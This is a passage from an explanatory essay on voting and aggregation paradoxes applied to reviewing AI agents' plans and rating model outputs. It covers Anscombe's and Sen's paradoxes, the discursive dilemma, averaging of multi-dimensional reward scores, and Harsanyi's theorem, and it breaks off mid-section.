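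Some restrictions on preferences prevent these failures. For example, if voters care equally about every part, they rank outcomes by how many parts differ from their own votes. Part-by-part majority minimises the total number of these disagreements, so any outcome that is better for one voter is worse for another. The managers' result was therefore acceptable when losing a tool counted as a loss of 1. The managers who lost 3 cared much more about one part than about the others.

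The other safe case is a shared order of importance. Suppose all voters rank the parts in the same order, and each part matters more to every voter than all the less important parts together. On the most important part where the part-by-part majority result differs from an alternative, more than half of the voters prefer the majority result, and for them that part outweighs all the other differences. A majority therefore prefers the result to any alternative. Benoît and Kornhauser call this a very strong assumption, and it fails for the managers because each cares most about a different tool.

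These guarantees mean little in large elections with few parts. Benoît and Kornhauser point out that, with thousands or millions of varied voters, almost every outcome is somebody's favourite, so almost none is Pareto-dominated. The theorems matter more when a handful of people review an agent's plan. Three reviewers have at most three favourite outcomes, while a plan with ten parts, each approved or rejected, has 1,024 possible outcomes.

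### What speaks for deciding part by part

Part-by-part majority also has advantages when preferences are separable. For example, Kadane proved that it then selects the *Condorcet winner*, if there is one. A Condorcet winner is an outcome that a majority prefers to each alternative in a head-to-head vote.

We can turn any other outcome into the part-by-part result by changing the parts where they differ, one at a time. Each change moves one part to the setting a majority prefers. Because preferences are separable, that majority prefers the change whatever the other parts are, so each new outcome beats the one before it. Every outcome except the part-by-part result therefore loses at least one head-to-head vote, so only the part-by-part result could be a Condorcet winner.

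When there is no Condorcet winner, majority preferences run in a circle, and the part-by-part result is somewhere on that circle. The managers are an example if losing a tool costs 3:

1. Starting from the default, two managers would gain from cancelling the third manager's tool, so the cancellation passes.
2. A different pair would gain from cancelling a second tool, so this passes too.
3. The remaining pair would gain from cancelling the last tool.
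4. All three managers are now at −1 and would rather return to the default.

The managers end up with an outcome worse than the default, even though they all vote honestly and know all the facts. A single consistent reviewer who approved the parts in turn would not. A majority supports each step, but no manager supports all three.

They may also be unable to reverse the result. Kadane studied a parliamentary rule called *division of the question*, which splits a proposal into separate votes. If the chair automatically divides every amendment, no amendment can overturn the part-by-part result. Everyone would support a motion to restore all three subscriptions, but if the motion were divided, each restoration would lose by two votes to one. Software that lets a team change only one part of an agent's plan at a time would have the same effect.

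Deciding part by part also means that voters with separable preferences cannot gain by voting against them, a property called *strategy-proofness*. A voter's answer about one part affects only that part, and they want the same outcome on it whatever happens to the others. In 1991 the economists Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou proved that, conversely, every strategy-proof rule decides part by part if voters can have any separable ranking and every combination of parts can win under some set of votes. For each part, such a rule specifies which groups of voters can get it accepted, and adding supporters never turns acceptance into refusal. Examples include majority voting on each part, requiring unanimity on each part, and giving each person control over a different part.

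With three or more yes/no parts, designers who want a rule that rewards honesty must use one that decides part by part. But by Benoît and Kornhauser's theorem, every part-by-part rule except a dictatorship sometimes selects a dominated outcome. In the managers' vote, each manager does best by voting for the two cancellations that help them and against the one that hurts, whatever the others do. Yet if losing a tool makes a manager worse off by 3, all three would be better off if everyone voted against every cancellation.

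### Purchases that only make sense in pairs

Non-separable preferences allow an even worse result. Suppose an agent offers to buy a scanner, a printer and a projector for three colleagues, whose budget covers any two. Buying all three would overdraw their account, which each considers the worst outcome. Each colleague votes for their favourite pair, and the votes are again YYN, YNY and NYY. Each item gets two of the three votes, so the agent buys all three and overdraws the account.

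Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that when voters have non-separable preferences, meaning that their preference on one part depends on the outcome of others, majority voting on each part can select the outcome that every voter ranks last. It can also fail to select a Condorcet winner. They report an example of such a paradox from an internet vote, and find that voting on the parts in sequence prevents the worst results.

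This couldn't happen with separable preferences. A voter with separable preferences ranks an outcome last only if they disagree with it on every part, so, as Benoît and Kornhauser note, anyone who voted for at least one winning option can't rank the result last. Under part-by-part majority voting, more than half of the voters agree with the result on any given part, so fewer than half can rank it last.

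Each colleague voted for something affordable, but the group's decision was unaffordable. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves when part-by-part majority voting preserves a restriction that every voter respects. It always does so if and only if the restriction, written as a logical formula, reduces to a list of conditions that each involve at most two parts.

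If every member's votes follow the rule "Don't buy both the scanner and the printer," majority votes on each item will too. Majorities for both items would share at least one person, who would have voted for both. The same is true of "Buy the printer only if we buy ink," because everyone who votes for the printer also votes for the ink. But "Don't buy all three" involves three parts and can't be reduced to conditions on two. Each purchase can win a majority, and each pair can have a supporter in common, even though no one supports all three.

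A result can respect a restriction and still be bad. Suppose the colleagues could afford only one item. This restriction does reduce to conditions on pairs, because it only rules out buying any two items together. If each colleague voted for a different item, every item would get one vote out of three and fail, and the group would buy nothing. The agent would stay within the budget, but all three colleagues might have preferred buying any one of the items to buying nothing.

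### When most voters lose most of the votes

Part-by-part majority can also produce a result that isn't bad for everyone but is bad for most people. Here five reviewers vote on three changes that an agent proposes to a shared document:

| Reviewer | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | N | N | 2 |
| 2 | N | Y | N | 2 |
| 3 | N | N | Y | 2 |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | 0 |
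| 5 | Y | Y | Y | 0 |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | |

Each change passes by three votes to two, but three of the five reviewers each lose on two of the three changes. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that a majority of voters can lose on a majority of the questions, which is now called *Anscombe's paradox*. The result isn't Pareto-dominated, because reviewers 4 and 5 get exactly what they want. But if each reviewer cares equally about all three changes, the reviewers would reject the whole set in favor of the default by three votes to two.

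The same problem can arise in party elections, where it is called *Ostrogorski's paradox* after Moisei Ostrogorski, who wrote about political parties around 1900. Suppose one party promises all three changes and another promises none. On each question, a majority agrees with the first party, but reviewers 1, 2 and 3 each agree with the second party on two of the three questions. If each reviewer votes for the party they agree with on more questions, the second party wins.

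The mathematician Carl Wagner showed in 1983 that large majorities rule out Anscombe's paradox. Under his *rule of three-fourths*, if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the voters across the questions, a majority of voters can't have lost on a majority of the questions.

The proof only requires counting votes. With n voters and m questions, there are nm individual votes. If the winning sides average at least three quarters of the voters, at most nm/4 votes are on the losing side. But if more than n/2 voters each lost on more than m/2 questions, there would be more than n/2 × m/2 = nm/4 losing votes, which contradicts that limit. In the five reviewers' case, the winning sides average only 60%.

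A similar count shows how much agreement is enough to rule out an action that harms everyone. Suppose each voter gains 1 from every accepted part they approved and loses c from every accepted part they opposed. If the average approval for the accepted parts is p, the average value per vote is p − c(1 − p). This is zero or more when p is at least c/(1 + c), so at least one voter is then no worse off than under the default. For c = 3 the threshold is 75%, and the managers were below it at 67%. For c = 9 it is 90%.

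Kadane collected some evidence that dividing a proposal changes what passes. Between 1967 and 1969, nine US states held votes on constitutional revisions. Five put the revision to voters as a single package, and all five packages failed. The other four divided their revisions into a total of 37 parts, of which 35 passed. Kadane's explanation is that most voters wanted reform, but each provision had a few fierce opponents, who together could defeat a single package but were too few to defeat most parts separately.

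Nine states are a small sample, and their revisions differed in content as well as in how the states presented them. Even if Kadane's explanation is right, separate votes may have saved good reforms from small groups of objectors, or they may have passed combinations that most voters would have rejected as a whole, as in Ostrogorski's paradox. The vote totals for each part are consistent with both.

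### Giving each part to a different person

Organisations often avoid voting by making one person responsible for each part of a decision. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this can also lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another. His example involves a prudish man, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread.

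If each man decides what he reads, the prude leaves the book alone and the lewd man reads it, but both would have preferred the prude to read it instead. Sen's theorem, known as the *liberal paradox*, shows that this kind of conflict arises for any rule that has to work for every possible set of preferences, follow any preference that everyone shares, and give each of at least two people the final say between some pair of outcomes. In some cases, such a rule must rank outcomes in a circle, with no best one.

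The same thing can happen when an agent sends each part of an action to a different specialist. Suppose a security engineer decides whether the agent may open a network connection, and an accountant decides whether it may make a payment. The connection is worth 1 to the engineer but −2 to the accountant, who must do the extra auditing. The payment is worth 1 to the accountant but −2 to the engineer, whose budget it comes from. Each approves the part they control, so each ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. Both would have preferred the default, even though their preferences are additive and they know all the facts.

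In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that people should be able to give up their rights over a decision when exercising those rights would leave them worse off. The engineer and the accountant could agree that neither will approve. Sen objected that enforcing such a bargain over private reading would require intrusive policing. Enforcement is easier in a company that logs every approval, but the two specialists can't make a deal if each sees only their own request.

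Dividing the decision is safe if nobody cares about the parts that other people control. It is also safe if everyone has the same separable preferences, because each specialist then makes the choice the others would have made. Most companies hope for something like the second case, but departments with separate budgets and targets may have different preferences.

### Requiring everyone to approve each part

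The simplest protection is to accept only the parts that every voter approves. If preferences are separable, nobody can end up worse off than under the default, because everyone wants each accepted part regardless of which other parts are accepted.

This rule blocks many good actions. In the managers' case it blocks all three cancellations. That is right if the managers value losing a tool at −3, but if they value it at −1, the three cancellations together would have been worth 1 to each of them. The problem can arise with only two people. Suppose an agent proposes two changes to a website, and the designer values the first at 3 and the second at −1, while the writer values them the other way round. Making both changes would be worth 2 to each of them, but each vetoes one, so they are left with the default.

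Requiring unanimous approval of every part quickly blocks more plans as the number of reviewers and parts grows. If each of five reviewers independently has a 90% chance of approving any given part, all five will approve it 59% of the time, and a ten-part plan will pass in full about once in 194 attempts. If each part needed only a majority, the same reviewers would pass the full plan 92% of the time. Real reviewers tend to agree about which parts are objectionable, so unanimity would probably block fewer plans than this, but one unusually cautious person could still stop any part.

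A lower threshold can offer a weaker guarantee. If an action has k accepted parts and fewer than one in k voters opposed each of them, the objectors can't add up to the whole group, so at least one voter approved every accepted part. With separable preferences, that voter prefers the result to the default, so the action can't be worse for everyone. The managers narrowly fail this condition because exactly one in three opposed each of the three parts. For ten accepted parts, the threshold is above 90% approval, which means unanimity in any group of ten or fewer.

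Even if everyone approves each part of an action, they may all reject the whole when their preferences aren't separable, meaning that their view of one part depends on what happens to the others. Suppose three people share responsibility for an archive kept in two copies, and each judges each deletion on the assumption that the other copy will stay. All three approve both deletions, so the agent destroys the archive, which none of them would have approved as a single action.

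## What goes wrong when people vote on each criterion an answer must meet?

Raters who check an answer against a list of criteria are judging facts about it. Even if they agree completely on which answers a system should give, they may disagree about whether a particular answer is safe. Their verdicts on the criteria have to be logically consistent with each other, but majority verdicts aren't always consistent.

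Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators who all accept that a system should give an output if and only if it is both safe and helpful. They judge one output as follows:

| Evaluator | Safe? | Helpful? | Give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator follows the rule, but the majority verdicts break it. If the system collects only the verdicts on safety and helpfulness and applies the rule itself, it gives an output that two of the three evaluators would withhold.

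With a third criterion, the system can give an output that all three evaluators would withhold. Suppose the output must also be accurate, and each evaluator thinks it fails a different criterion. The output passes each criterion by two votes to one, but no evaluator thinks it passes all three.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with the same votes. The employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and everyone can bear the loss of pay. Each of three workers rejects a different condition and accepts the other two. Each condition therefore wins a majority, although all three workers oppose the purchase.

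The three managers who voted on cancelling subscriptions also voted in this pattern, but they wanted different things, so a result nobody voted for could still be a good compromise. The workers have nothing to compromise over, because they all agree that any unmet condition rules out the purchase. The majority verdicts might still be right. If the guard is effective, the danger serious and the loss bearable, each worker is wrong about one condition and therefore wrong to oppose the purchase.

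### How much agreement on each criterion is enough?

Suppose an answer must meet m criteria, and at least a share 1 − e of the raters approve each one. At most a share e objects to any given criterion, so even if no one objects twice, the objectors make up at most me of the group. Everyone else approves every criterion, so the share who endorse the whole answer is at least

1 − me

No better guarantee is possible from these figures alone, because if each objector rejects only one criterion, the share who approve everything is exactly 1 − me (or zero, once me reaches 1). If some criteria attract more objections than others, we subtract the sum of the separate objecting shares from 1 instead.

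If at most a share e of raters rejects each of m criteria, at least 1 − me of raters endorse the whole answer. To guarantee a majority, e must be below 1/(2m). Each criterion therefore needs more than 83.3% approval when there are three criteria, and more than 95% when there are ten. If ten criteria each get 94% approval, as few as 40% of raters may endorse the whole answer.

In a small group, it is easier to count objections. If the total number of "no" verdicts across all criteria is less than half the number of raters, most raters approved the answer on every criterion. Five raters who check ten criteria give 50 verdicts, and at most two can be "no" to guarantee that at least three of the raters approved everything.

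These are worst cases. With ten criteria at 90% approval each, the bound guarantees nothing, because a different tenth of the raters might reject each criterion. But if the same tenth rejects all of them, 90% endorse the answer, and if objections to different criteria are independent, about 35% do. The approval rates are the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart a developer would need to keep each rater's full set of answers and count the people who approved every criterion.

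### From a courtroom puzzle to a theorem

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and a third finds both. The defendant is liable if the court derives its verdict from majority votes on the two issues, but not if the judges vote directly on the verdict.

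The philosopher Philip Pettit recognised a more general problem in this puzzle and named it the *discursive dilemma* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012). A group that lets the majority decide every connected question may contradict itself, so staying consistent sometimes means overruling a majority.

The dilemma also arises when any one of several faults is enough to block an output. Suppose a company blocks any output that is dangerous or false. One reviewer thinks an output is only dangerous, another thinks it is only false, and a third sees no fault. Most reviewers say it isn't dangerous and most say it isn't false, yet most would block it.

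The problem can also arise when the votes are spread over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. The earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. A team that writes rules for a model's behaviour one at a time, by majority vote, could have the same problem.

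List and Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid the dilemma. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, such as "the output is safe" and "the output is helpful", along with the claim that both are true and its negation. Each person's own judgments are complete and logically consistent. The rule for combining them should meet these conditions:

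- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of judgments that such people could submit.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on people's judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- Completeness: for every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation.
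- Consistency: the group never accepts both a claim and its negation.
- Deductive closure: the group accepts every claim on the list that follows from the claims it has accepted.

List and Pettit prove that no rule meets all six conditions. The three evaluators' judgments are enough to show this for a group of three. Two of them accept "safe", two accept "helpful" and two accept "not both". By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, and it matters in the same way for every claim, so the group must accept all three claims or none of them. Accepting all three would be a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", since it hasn't accepted "not both". This fails too, because "safe" follows from "both" and the group hasn't accepted "safe".

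The proof extends to any larger odd number of people by adding them in pairs, one who accepts both criteria and one who accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so their totals stay equal. With an even number of people, half can accept "both" and half "not both". The group must then accept both of these claims, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

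### Ways around the theorem

A group can avoid the dilemma by giving up one of the conditions. For example, it could give up anonymity by letting one person decide whenever the majority verdicts conflict.

A more common solution is to vote only on the criteria and derive the verdict from them. This gives up systematicity, because the group ignores what people think of the verdict. List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about which claims should take priority. For example, some raters may treat "safe" as a single judgment, while others derive it from smaller ones, such as whether the answer contains dangerous details and whether it encourages the reader to use them. Voting on the smaller questions can produce the opposite outcome from voting on "safe" directly, so whoever writes the list of criteria has some control over the result.

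Systematicity also requires a group to treat "safe" and "not safe" alike, which a cautious developer may not want. Suppose a single objection is enough to fail a criterion, and also enough to withhold the output. The group then accepts an output as safe and helpful exactly when every rater does, which is also when every rater would give the output. Its verdicts therefore never contradict one another, but the group will withhold a great many outputs.

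Alternatively, the group could give up completeness and leave some claims undecided. List and Pettit report that if a group votes on k claims and accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, the accepted claims are always consistent. As with the similar threshold for the parts of an action, at least one person must then accept every accepted claim, and that person is consistent. For "safe", "helpful" and "give it", the threshold is more than two thirds. Two of the three evaluators call the output safe, two call it helpful, and two would withhold it. None of these majorities exceeds two thirds, so the group reaches no judgment and the default decides what happens.

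Conitzer and colleagues mention another strategy of considering only consistent results and choosing the one "closest" to what people reported. If closeness means the fewest disagreements with the nine answers in the table, their own example ends in a three-way tie. Giving the output as safe and helpful, withholding it as safe but unhelpful, and withholding it as helpful but unsafe each conflict with four answers. The method works better when each of three evaluators rejects a different one of three criteria. Giving the output then conflicts with six of the twelve answers, while withholding it for failing any one criterion conflicts with four.

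### Which sets of questions are safe for majority voting?

Majority voting can give inconsistent results only for some sets of questions. A *minimal contradiction* is a set of claims that can't all be true, but could be if any one of them were dropped. Grandi reports that the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved in 2007 that majority voting by an odd number of people is always consistent exactly when no minimal contradiction contains more than two claims. This is the counterpart for judgments of Grandi's result about restrictions such as the budget for office equipment.

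The safe-and-helpful example fails this test. "Safe", "helpful" and "withhold it" can't all be true under the agreed rule, but any two of them can. If each of three people rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, a majority accepts each claim, and the results contradict each other. These are the three evaluators' judgments. The same method works for any minimal contradiction of three or more claims.

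A weaker rule would pass the test. Suppose the evaluators agree that an output must be safe and helpful to be released, but not that every safe and helpful output must be released. The only minimal contradictions are then "release it" with "not safe", and "release it" with "not helpful". The evaluators can decide all three questions by majority vote and will never release an output that most of them consider unsafe or unhelpful. In the example, they would withhold the output without contradicting themselves. But they couldn't name a criterion it had failed, so the decision would be hard to explain and the developer would have little idea of what to fix.

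Questions about different points on one scale also pass. If an answer that is safe for children is always safe for adults, the only contradiction is to judge an answer safe for children but not safe for adults.

Nehring and Puppe's condition concerns only contradictions among the claims that people vote on. If people vote on safety, helpfulness and accuracy but not on the verdict, the majority results can't contradict each other. The system can still give an output that everyone would withhold, but without a vote on the verdict, the results contain no evidence of that disagreement.

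### When raters differ only in how strict they are

The dilemma can also disappear because of how people's opinions line up. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls a set of opinions *unidimensionally aligned* if we can arrange the people from left to right so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. For example, five raters might differ only in strictness:

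| Claim | Rater 1 (strictest) | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 (most lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With an odd number of people, any majority starts from one end of the row and contains more than half of the group, so it always includes the person in the middle. The majority verdicts are therefore that person's verdicts, and they are consistent because that person is. With an even number, the group adopts any verdict that the two people in the middle share, and it ties on any claim on which they disagree.

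The three evaluators in Conitzer and colleagues' example can't be arranged in this way. Each is alone in their judgment of some claim, so whoever stood in the middle would disagree with the people on both sides about that claim.

Opinions on the verdict have to be aligned, as well as opinions on each criterion. Suppose five raters are numbered from most to least cautious about risk, and the least cautious are also the most impatient with long warnings. Raters 3, 4 and 5 find a heavily hedged answer safe, while raters 1 to 4 find it helpful. Opinions on each criterion are aligned, but opinions on the verdict are not, because only raters 3 and 4 would give the answer and the raters on both sides of them would withhold it. The answer passes on safety by three votes to two and on helpfulness by four to one, yet the group would vote three to two to withhold it.

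Alignment is therefore plausible when raters differ mainly in general strictness. It is much less plausible when a safety team worries about harm and a product team worries about useless answers, which is when an organisation most needs a rule for combining their views. List notes that alignment guarantees consistency, but that a group can also be consistent without it. He and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring people's views closer to a pattern that produces consistent majority votes, though they also cite research that questions this.

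### Should a group vote on the criteria or on the verdict?

A commenter on the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* argues that when the two methods disagree, the group should simply vote on the question it has to answer. In the contract case, two of the three judges think the defendant isn't liable, and the commenter sees no reason to replace their conclusion with one derived from majorities made up of different people. A defender of the post replies that some groups have to vote on the criteria. For example, trustees may have to show that they considered each of the founder's instructions, and people may be less honest about a controversial verdict than about the points that lead to it.

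If there is a fact about whether the output is good, we can also ask which method finds it more often. Suppose three evaluators are each right 70% of the time on each of two criteria, and all their errors are independent. On a single criterion, the majority is right when all three evaluators are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If the group votes on each criterion, it therefore accepts an output that meets both criteria with probability 0.784², or about 61%. If the group votes on the verdict, each evaluator accepts such an output only when they judge both criteria correctly, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. A majority then accepts it about 49% of the time. The same method gives the acceptance rates for bad outputs, and for a rule that requires all three evaluators to accept the whole output:

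| Rule | Output meets both criteria | Output fails one | Output fails both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on each criterion | 61% | 17% | 5% |
| Majority on the verdict | 49% | 11% | 2% |
| Unanimity on the verdict | 12% | 0.9% | 0.07% |

Voting on the criteria accepts more good outputs and more bad ones. This doesn't depend on the 70% figure. If a majority approves the whole output, that majority also approves every criterion, so criterion voting accepts everything that verdict voting accepts. Any others it accepts may be good or bad. Verdict voting is therefore more cautious whenever an output has to meet every criterion.

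With three evaluators and two criteria, the methods disagree only when one evaluator finds the output safe but unhelpful, another finds it helpful but unsafe, and the third finds it both. These are the votes in Conitzer and colleagues' example. To choose between the methods, we therefore need to know how likely an output with these votes is to be good.

Suppose half of all outputs meet each criterion, independently of the other. Each two-to-one vote is then right 70% of the time, the same as a single vote, because two opposing votes cancel out. The chance that both votes are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so if a wrong acceptance is as bad as a wrong refusal, it is slightly better to withhold the output. But if 90% of outputs meet each criterion, the chance that this output meets both rises to about 91%. Giving it is then better unless a wrong acceptance is more than about ten times as bad as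 a wrong refusal.

Wrongly accepting an answer about cooking does little more harm than wrongly refusing one, so voting on the criteria usually makes sense. Wrongly accepting an answer about mixing household chemicals could injure someone, while after a wrong refusal the user would have to look elsewhere. Verdict voting might be better there even if most answers are good, and a developer might reasonably want unanimity.

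Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compare criterion voting with verdict voting using the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that if voters judge a yes/no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. They find that criterion voting is always better if the aim is to reach the right verdict for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, criterion voting is still better in most cases, but verdict voting is sometimes more reliable. In the case where half of all outputs meet each criterion, for example, verdict voting is right 80.9% of the time and criterion voting 80.7%.

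The difference is much greater in larger groups. As the number of evaluators grows, criterion voting becomes almost certain to be right about each criterion, and therefore about the output. But an evaluator who is right 70% of the time on each criterion has only a 49% chance of accepting a good output. Because that is below half, adding evaluators makes the majority more likely to reject it. With 1,001 evaluators, a vote on the verdict accepts a good output only about 26% of the time.

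A large group voting on the overall verdict will probably reject a good output unless each evaluator has a better than even chance of judging every criterion correctly. If errors are independent, that requires accuracy above about 71% on each of two criteria, 79% on each of three and 93% on each of ten, so longer lists make rejection more likely. Long lists are also a problem for small groups, whether they vote on the verdict or on each criterion. Three evaluators with 70% accuracy on each criterion would accept an output that meets all ten criteria about 9% of the time if they voted on each criterion, and about 0.2% of the time if they voted on the verdict. Developers who train models with rules that require every criterion to be met face the same difficulty when their judges make mistakes.

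These calculations assume independent errors, but an evaluator who dislikes an answer's tone may mark it down for both safety and helpfulness, and several evaluators may miss the same factual mistake. If each evaluator tends to approve or reject all the criteria together, the two methods will rarely disagree. If all the evaluators make the same mistakes, adding evaluators won't improve either method much.

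The calculations also assume that people answer honestly, but voting on criteria can give them a reason not to. Evaluator 1 in the original example finds the output safe but unhelpful and wants the system to withhold it. If the group votes on each criterion, evaluator 1 can get this result by falsely marking the output unsafe, which makes safety fail by two votes to one. Voting on each part rewards honesty when people have separable preferences about the parts, but evaluator 1 cares about the verdict. If the group voted on the verdict instead, evaluator 1 could get the same result by honestly voting "no".

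Some of the disagreement between the methods comes from forcing each opinion into a yes or no. Another commenter on the forum post suggests asking people for probabilities. Suppose evaluator 1 gives a 90% chance that the output is safe and a 20% chance that it is helpful, evaluator 2 gives the reverse, and evaluator 3 gives 90% for both. If safety and helpfulness are independent, multiplying each evaluator's two probabilities gives an 18%, 18% and 81% chance that the output is good, for an average of 39%. Averaging the answers on each criterion first gives 67% for both safety and helpfulness, and multiplying these gives 44%. The two results still differ, as the commenter acknowledges they generally will, but both are now below one half.

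## Can averaged scores on separate dimensions favour an answer that every rater likes less?

Yes. It can happen when raters disagree both about how an answer scores and about how much each reward dimension matters. Suppose two raters score answers from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness. Rater A gives safety a weight of 0.9 and helpfulness 0.1, and rater B does the reverse. Both score answer Y at 0.5 on each dimension, but they disagree about answer X:

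| | Safety of X | Helpfulness of X | Rater's overall value for X | Rater's overall value for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Rater B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.5 |

Rater A values X at 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. Rater B's weights and scores are reversed, so B also values X at 0.28. Both prefer Y. But a developer who averages the raters' scores on each dimension gets 0.6 on both for X and 0.5 on both for Y, so X wins however the developer weights the dimensions, even though it is Pareto-dominated.

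Each rater has additive values, so scoring the dimensions separately would work if either were the only rater. The problem comes from averaging their scores. A cares a great deal about safety and finds X unsafe, while B hardly cares about safety and finds X perfectly safe, yet the average safety score counts both opinions equally. The same happens for helpfulness, with the raters' roles swapped.

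### When does the order of averaging matter?

The developer averaged each dimension across raters and then combined the dimensions. Suppose the developer instead combined each rater's scores using that rater's own weights, and then averaged the totals. X would get 0.28 and Y would get 0.5, so Y, the answer both raters prefer, would win.

Let w be a rater's weight on a dimension and s the score they give. If the developer uses the raters' average weights, the two orders differ by

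average of raters' totals − total from averaged scores = sum over dimensions of cov(w, s)

Here cov(w, s) is the *covariance*, the average of w × s minus the average of w times the average of s. It is negative when the people who care most about a dimension tend to give lower scores on it. For safety in the example, the average of w × s is 0.14 and the product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the covariance is −0.16. Helpfulness adds another −0.16, for a total of −0.32, which equals 0.28 − 0.6.

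The two orders therefore agree if all raters share the same weights, because weights that don't vary can't be correlated with scores. They also agree if all raters give the same scores, if weights and scores vary but are uncorrelated on every dimension, or if the gap is the same for every answer.

Moderate disagreement about weights may also be harmless. If each rater in the example put a weight of 0.6 on their favoured dimension instead of 0.9, they would value X at 0.52 and prefer it to Y, which matches the ranking from the developer's averages. The raters prefer Y only when that weight exceeds 0.625.

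A positive correlation can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose A scores X at 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and B does the reverse, so each gives the higher score on the dimension they care about. Both value X at 0.92, but its average score on each dimension is only 0.6. An answer that both raters score at 0.7 on both dimensions would beat X, although both raters like X more.

These guarantees hold only for sums. When raters multiply safety by helpfulness, averaging each dimension first can give a different result from multiplying first, as with the three evaluators' probabilities. It can even favour an answer that every rater likes less. Suppose one rater gives answer X 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and the other gives it 0 and 1. Each rater's product is 0, but the averages are 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25. If both raters give answer Y 0.4 on each dimension, each rater's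 product is 0.16, and so is the product of the averages. Both raters prefer Y, but X wins on the averages.

### How much do raters disagree?

Raters often give the same response different scores, at least on sensitive topics. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's responses to prompts about gender. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale. The 1,761 responses had about three raters each, and raters of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases. Across the five dimensions, the rate ranged only from 84.5% for sensitivity to 86.2% for helpfulness.

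That figure counts any difference, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it may overstate the disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a better measure. It equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of six demographic groups, so even people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning often disagreed.

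Some of the disagreement was systematic. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6% less helpful than younger people did. Of the responses rated emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic. The model had no safety filtering, which probably made such mixed ratings more common than they would be for a commercial assistant.

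The reversal requires raters to disagree about scores, and it also requires their scores to be correlated with how much they care about each dimension. Ali and colleagues report how people scored each dimension but not how much each person cared about it, so their results don't show how weights and scores are correlated. A negative correlation is plausible, because someone who worries about safety may look harder for dangers, find more of them and so give lower safety scores. A developer could check for the reversal by asking each rater for an overall verdict as well as separate scores.

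The study also tested ways of combining raters' scores on a single dimension, toxicity. Training on every individual rating reduced the models' toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.229 for averaged ratings and 0.158 for majority votes. Averaging therefore lost little when there was only one dimension, so raters could not disagree about how to weight different dimensions.

### Should a unanimous preference always win?

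In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for adding up people's overall values. His theorem concerns prospects, which are options with uncertain results. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state it with these premises:

- Each person's evaluation of prospects follows expected utility theory, which ranks a prospect by the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
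- The overall moral evaluation follows the same theory.
- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall evaluation must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin (1994) gives the formula as u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b, and notes that the result follows even if the third premise requires only that society be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is.

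Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example about fruit to explain why the utilities add up. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one prospect, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the other, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both prospects, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both, so the prospects must be equally good overall.

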